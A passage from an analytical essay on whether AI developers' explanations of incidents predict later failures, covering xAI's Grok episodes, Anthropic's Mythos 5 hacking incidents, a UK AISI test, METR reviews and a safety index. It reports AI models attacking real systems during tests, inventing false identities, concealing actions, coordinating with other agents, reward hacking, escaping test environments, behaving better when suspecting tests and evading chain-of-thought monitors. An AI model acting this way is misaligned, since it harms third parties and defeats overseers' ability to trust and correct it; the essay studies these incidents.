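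| Disclosure and action: hospital programme | Kachalia and colleagues | About a third fewer claims | No comparison hospitals; claims, not injuries |

The amount an organisation disclosed was the weakest predictor of later failures, probably because it reflects both how much goes wrong and how willing people are to talk about it, which can cancel each other out. Studies of recalls and hospital programmes had more encouraging results, but the organisations in them also repaired cars or compensated patients, so disclosure may not explain the results.

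Several results fit the idea that specific commitments predict better than tone. CFO describes the explanations that did well in the 2004 study as internal, controllable and specific. Chance and colleagues found that self-blaming companies gave more detail about the problem, while the others offered "only vague generalizations". According to Quirk's, a market research magazine, Ferris, one of the researchers, also said that accepting blame was not enough unless companies explained how they would fix the problem. Lehmberg and Tangpong counted all self-blaming sentences, including vague ones, and found no benefit.

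This is still indirect evidence, because companies that accept blame also tend to give details. To separate the two, researchers would need enough companies that did only one of them. After the pharmacy chatbot recommends a double dose, its developer could write, "We are deeply sorry and will do better", which accepts blame but promises nothing specific. Or it could write, "Our supplier's list was wrong, and a pharmacist now checks every dose on it", which blames someone else but names a repair. If details matter more than accepting blame, companies that write the second kind of statement should repeat their failures less often than companies that write the first.

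A specific commitment could be a good sign because a company has to understand a fault before it can name a repair. Outsiders can also check whether the repair happened, which makes an empty promise riskier. Wang and colleagues did not expect companies to start using action terms just for show, since they thought vague warnings served mainly to reduce the cost of lawsuits. That seems optimistic, because adding a verb is easy, although a promise with a date and a measurable result is harder to fake.

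### Applying the results to AI developers

The warning against judging organisations by how many incidents they report applies strongly to AI developers, which have no shared database, no common definition of an incident and no reliable count equivalent to hospital admissions. English hospitals had all three, and their reporting rates still did not show which were safer.

The findings about detail concern how managers explain bad news, so they could also apply to AI developers, who publish a lot of explanations. But companies write to shareholders every year, whether the news is good or bad, while AI developers mostly choose which failures to explain.

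Properly testing whether public explanations predict later failures would take many incidents at similar companies. In the first section's invented example, 20% of incidents recurred when companies accepted responsibility and 40% when they blamed outsiders. Researchers would need about 80 incidents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. They might find that many AI incidents in the press, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and incidents at the same company are not independent. If the company with the most incidents also apologised often, its habits could determine the result.

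The recall study could compare voluntary action with forced action because a regulator had the power to make carmakers act. Governments have rarely forced AI developers to withdraw a product. AI developers also lack the outside investigators that airlines have, and usually classify their own failures. They replace their models so often that a repair may no longer matter by the time anyone could measure its effect.

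Barnett and Wang could not tell which established airlines were safer, even with data from 44.7 million flights, so a few years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence of which developer is most careful. Researchers would have to study smaller, more frequent failures, although among airlines these did not show which had the higher risk of death. They could also check whether a developer made the specific repairs it promised, which doesn't require waiting for another accident.

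## What AI developers said and what happened next

Outsiders cannot count AI developers' failures fairly, so they cannot reliably rank developers by how often they fail and compare that with a ranking of how candidly they explain their failures. There are also too few companies for a match between the two rankings to mean much.

### Why a league table would mislead

Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents in a year and discloses 80% of them, so the public hears of 16. Another has 60 and discloses 10%, so the public hears of 6. The second developer has three times as many incidents but appears to have fewer than half as many. It could disclose a quarter of them, or 15, and still look slightly safer. Outsiders can't work out the true totals because they don't know the disclosure rates.

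A company may not know how many incidents its models have caused, because the count depends on how hard its staff look, and a company that never looked could truthfully say it knew of none. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into other people's systems. In August staff found a fourth in a batch of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

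The other difficulty is the small number of companies. Five developers can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and if candour had nothing to do with safety, every order would be equally likely. One order matches the safety ranking perfectly, and four differ from it by a single swap between neighbours. The chance of a match at least that good is 5/120, or 4.2%, which passes the usual 5% test. Allowing a second swap, between two other neighbours, adds three orders and raises the chance to 8/120, or 6.7%, which is too high to pass.

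This is the more lenient, one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether candid companies are safer. Candour could be a fairly good guide to safety and still fail it.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, since its leaders, lawyers and willingness to disclose usually vary less from year to year than between companies. But its models, their number of users, and the attention the company gets from journalists and governments all change quickly.

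### Four explanations for Grok

xAI has had to explain its chatbot, Grok, repeatedly since early 2025.

| Date | What Grok did | Cause the company named | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Reversed the change |
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in unrelated answers | An unauthorised change that got round code review | Publish Grok's instructions, stop staff changing them without review, and monitor its answers round the clock |
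| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update that brought back old instructions and led Grok to echo users' posts | Apologised, removed the old code and published the new instructions |
| January 2026 | Edited photographs to make sexualised images of real women and some children | Users who asked for illegal content | Limited image tools on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes |

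In February, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not yet "fully absorbed" the company's culture. In Weiner's terms this is a temporary cause, so anyone who accepted the explanation would not have expected a repeat. But Babuschkin also said the employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. An employee's ability to do that was a lasting weakness, and a reader who noticed it could have predicted the incident in May.

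xAI's promises in May were much more specific, and it kept at least the first. Because it published Grok's instructions, outsiders could see in early July that it had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The promised review probably could not have prevented the July failure, since xAI did not describe that update as unauthorised. A review stops a bad change only if the reviewers think it is bad.

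The promise of round-the-clock monitoring fared worse. By xAI's own account, the faulty update was live for 16 hours.

In July, Musk at first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Three days later, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior", gave a timeline and quoted the instructions that had caused it. xAI came closer to taking responsibility here than in the other three cases, although it stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

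The cause xAI named in July and the fix it made had little to do with images, so the July account was little help in predicting the January failure. Whether January was a recurrence depends on how broadly a researcher defines the cause. xAI had again released something with weak safeguards and fixed it after a public outcry, though faulty text instructions were not to blame this time. xAI had also been warned in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge used the "spicy" setting of Grok's video tool and got topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

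In January the company went back to blaming users. X, xAI's social network, said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI sent some journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". After the restrictions, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

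The sequence gives some support to the idea that failures are more likely to recur after a developer blames an individual or users, because similar trouble followed both explanations of that kind. But trouble also followed the more candid explanation in July.

There are other explanations for what happened. In late December 2025, X had made it much easier to edit other people's photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A small company with the same safeguards would have done far less harm. The January restrictions may also owe more to legal pressure than to learning from the failure. Regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British government had said it would bring into force a ban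 on creating such images.

### Anthropic's first account and the UK test

Anthropic's three incidents became public on 30 July 2026. In each, an outside company had built a hacking exercise in which Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

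Anthropic wrote in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Since Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, a reader would have expected the problem to largely disappear once testers blocked internet access and described the exercise accurately.

Five days later the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an incident during a hacking exercise. Its staff had deliberately given models internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what happened. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

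Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident was a near miss, since AISI noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance.

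Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The models probably differ by less than this gap, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But in other runs the model had everything it needed and misbehaved anyway, so the set-up cannot be the whole explanation.

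In the UK incident, the same model behaved in much the same way without the misconfiguration that Anthropic stressed in its account of the other three. That makes it a fairer test of Anthropic's explanation. The incident took place between 25 and 28 July, before Anthropic published the account, so it was not a recurrence after a promised fix.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic first responded that the UK incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Like some of OpenAI's statements that summer, this response described one company's failure as a problem for everybody. Anthropic also wrote on X that it was working with AISI to learn more about what the model had understood (Engadget, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went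 on a hacking spree*).

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models. It said the models had engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence so that they could carry on, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company still maintained that its internal security had not contributed to the three incidents it had found, which was true in that they happened on a partner's systems. It conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

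Anthropic also disclosed that flaws in its training tasks, such as tasks a model can complete only by cheating, were an unusually large source of misbehaviour. It said it had stopped changing the training tasks for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also said human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

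To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not go as far, so the experiment supports the company's view that cleaning up the training had helped. However, it cannot show what caused the July incidents.

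On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its original explanation, writing that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. When its researchers changed the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no single root cause. They found that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

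In the same post, Anthropic accurately wrote that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done in the company's four incidents. The post did not cover the UK incident, in which Mythos 5 had done both, as AISI had reported five weeks earlier. Someone who read only Anthropic's post would have gotten a milder picture of the same model.

On 23 October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Over 12 weeks, the company's explanation had shifted from a badly configured test to a dishonest model. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident shifted in the same direction over five weeks.

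Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5, written even before the July account, would have been a better guide. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model behaved better than other developers' models, but that it sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals and that internal measurements suggested the model knew these were transgressions. This admission described almost exactly what followed, although the general claim that the model behaved better was misleading about this kind of behaviour.

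Outside scrutiny explains at least some of Anthropic's candour. Anthropic began its search in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had invited to investigate. In August, the European Commission also gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models. The incidents themselves are harder to attribute to more capable models, since the fourth happened in January and involved an early version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

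Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information, making it considerably broader than METR's six days at OpenAI. Anthropic was less open with AISI. In September it released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Part of the reason may be that AISI was still rebuilding its test systems after the incident. It had tested the model by October.

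### Whether newer models behave better

AISI and Anthropic both replayed the UK incident in simulation to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary that the model had used to keep track of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would do harm, but it still attacked every time even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

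Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that its targets were real, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026).

The model's arguments for carrying on were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They could not show whether the bad reasoning caused the attacks or only excused them.

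Bad reasoning of this kind also makes monitoring a model's chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic tested monitors that read the chain of thought after the event, and the monitors missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat nothing as real.

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hypothesises that better training was responsible, and found in a separate test that adding training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning.

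AISI thinks part of the improvement may instead come from models suspecting that they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5, a still newer model, never attacked in its replays, but it also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as the main disagreement between the two organisations.

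A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also look more dangerous than it is, if it correctly concludes that its targets are imaginary and attacks them freely. Anthropic's newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had written that real people were simulated.

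The fall from 80% to 30% is therefore some evidence that Anthropic repaired a cause it had named, but it is hard to say how much. Claude's behaviour in ordinary use would be a better test, and Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because few customers ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The problem also extends beyond one company. In the AISI replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

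### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. These are forecasts rather than explanations of a failure, so outsiders can check the company's reasoning before anything has gone wrong. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to mid-July, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

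METR's staff reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

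If METR is right, Anthropic reached the correct answer for a reason that will stop applying as its models improve. A long run of accurate reassurances would then be weak evidence that the next one is accurate, much as the shuttle's safe landings before the Columbia disaster were weak evidence that the next flight would be safe.

Another part of the report concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous report on this in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to how its questions were framed. METR also pointed out that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

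That criticism proved a better forecast than the report itself. In November METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the main reason was probably that AI was helping with the research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

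Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but the company was also preparing to sell shares and was legally required to tell investors about important risks.

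The two autumn reviews had different weaknesses. In October, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In November, METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, so readers have to trust METR's summary of that evidence.

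### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident was a better guide to its next model than its July account. The July account would have led readers to expect a stronger test environment to solve the problem. The August account also named the company's own training as a cause, so readers could infer that another model trained in a similar way would have the same fault.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that the model attacked targets outside its exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. The usual caveats apply because AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks and every target was imaginary. AISI later left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident because the model so often recognised that it was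 in a simulation.

On 28 September, the day AISI published those results, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, said the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

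OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model is the best public evidence that it kept the promise it made after the 2025 sycophancy episode to let behaviour problems block a launch. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, and a company that only wanted to seem careful could have released it with a frank list of its faults. OpenAI had also named an internal standard that the model failed, so the decision does not look like a cover for an ordinary delay.

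The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident in particular. Only a few weeks earlier, after publishing its August account, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which did worse than its predecessors on the behaviour at issue. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been so much worse that any developer would have held it back.

Political pressure was also at its height. The breach of Australian government websites had just become public, and a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing titled "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) reproduces the evidence METR's president gave there. Whatever OpenAI had learned, another escape that month could have harmed it far more than a late product.

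OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It would be useful to compare Astra with the shelved model on the tests that model failed, using the same pass mark. A large improvement would suggest that the seven weeks of extra work had fixed something. If OpenAI had changed the pass mark instead, the pause would have been mostly for show.

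### What outside ratings reward

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large risks from AI, has experts grade developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
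| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute concluded that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It said this made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Four companies, including Anthropic, had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

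That finding is relevant, but the reviewers judged general promises and lobbying. They did not test whether a company's explanation of one failure predicted its next one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. It is easier to verify that companies weakened their pledges, since anyone can compare the old text with the new.

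Disclosure clearly raises a company's grade to some extent. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Those five averaged 1.83, far above the others' 0.58, although Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Part of the link between answering the survey and scoring well is built in, because answering counts towards information sharing, one of the six graded areas. Removing that area and recalculating from the published letter grades leaves the top four companies in the same order. But reviewers also relied on companies' own documents in most of the other areas. They criticised xAI because there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", and a company that doesn't answer the survey gives reviewers less evidence of one.

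xAI's silence does not fully explain its fall from fourth place to seventh, because it also got an F for current harms, where reviewers looked at safety tests and reported incidents as well as company policies. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor safety from one with poor transparency, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. This year it added a measure of major incidents and how companies responded to them. A developer that discloses an incident could lose marks on that measure but gain them for openness elsewhere. Because the reviewers set their own weights, nobody can predict whether disclosure would help the developer's grade.

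Within weeks of the reviewers' deadline, the companies ranked first and second had the most serious known incidents of the year. The first example in this section would lead one to expect this, even though it looks embarrassing for the index. Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records, let outsiders examine them and had AISI testing their models. A company that did none of this could have had the same incidents without anyone hearing of them. Anthropic and OpenAI are also not the only companies known to have had trouble. AISI cites a Reuters report that a Meta model hacked another company during a test.

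METR has a way to reduce this bias. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much private information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

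All 44 predate the explanations that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in the summer, and they weaken any claim that the July incidents came without warning. They also make it harder to blame one company's culture, because similar behaviour appeared at several. But the record includes only what four companies volunteered, and xAI was not one of them. Totals for each company would also favour the one with the worst logs, because it would have fewer cases to report.

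METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The researchers would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. With that access, they could compare a company's explanation with the evidence and check whether its proposed fix addressed the cause, without waiting for another failure.
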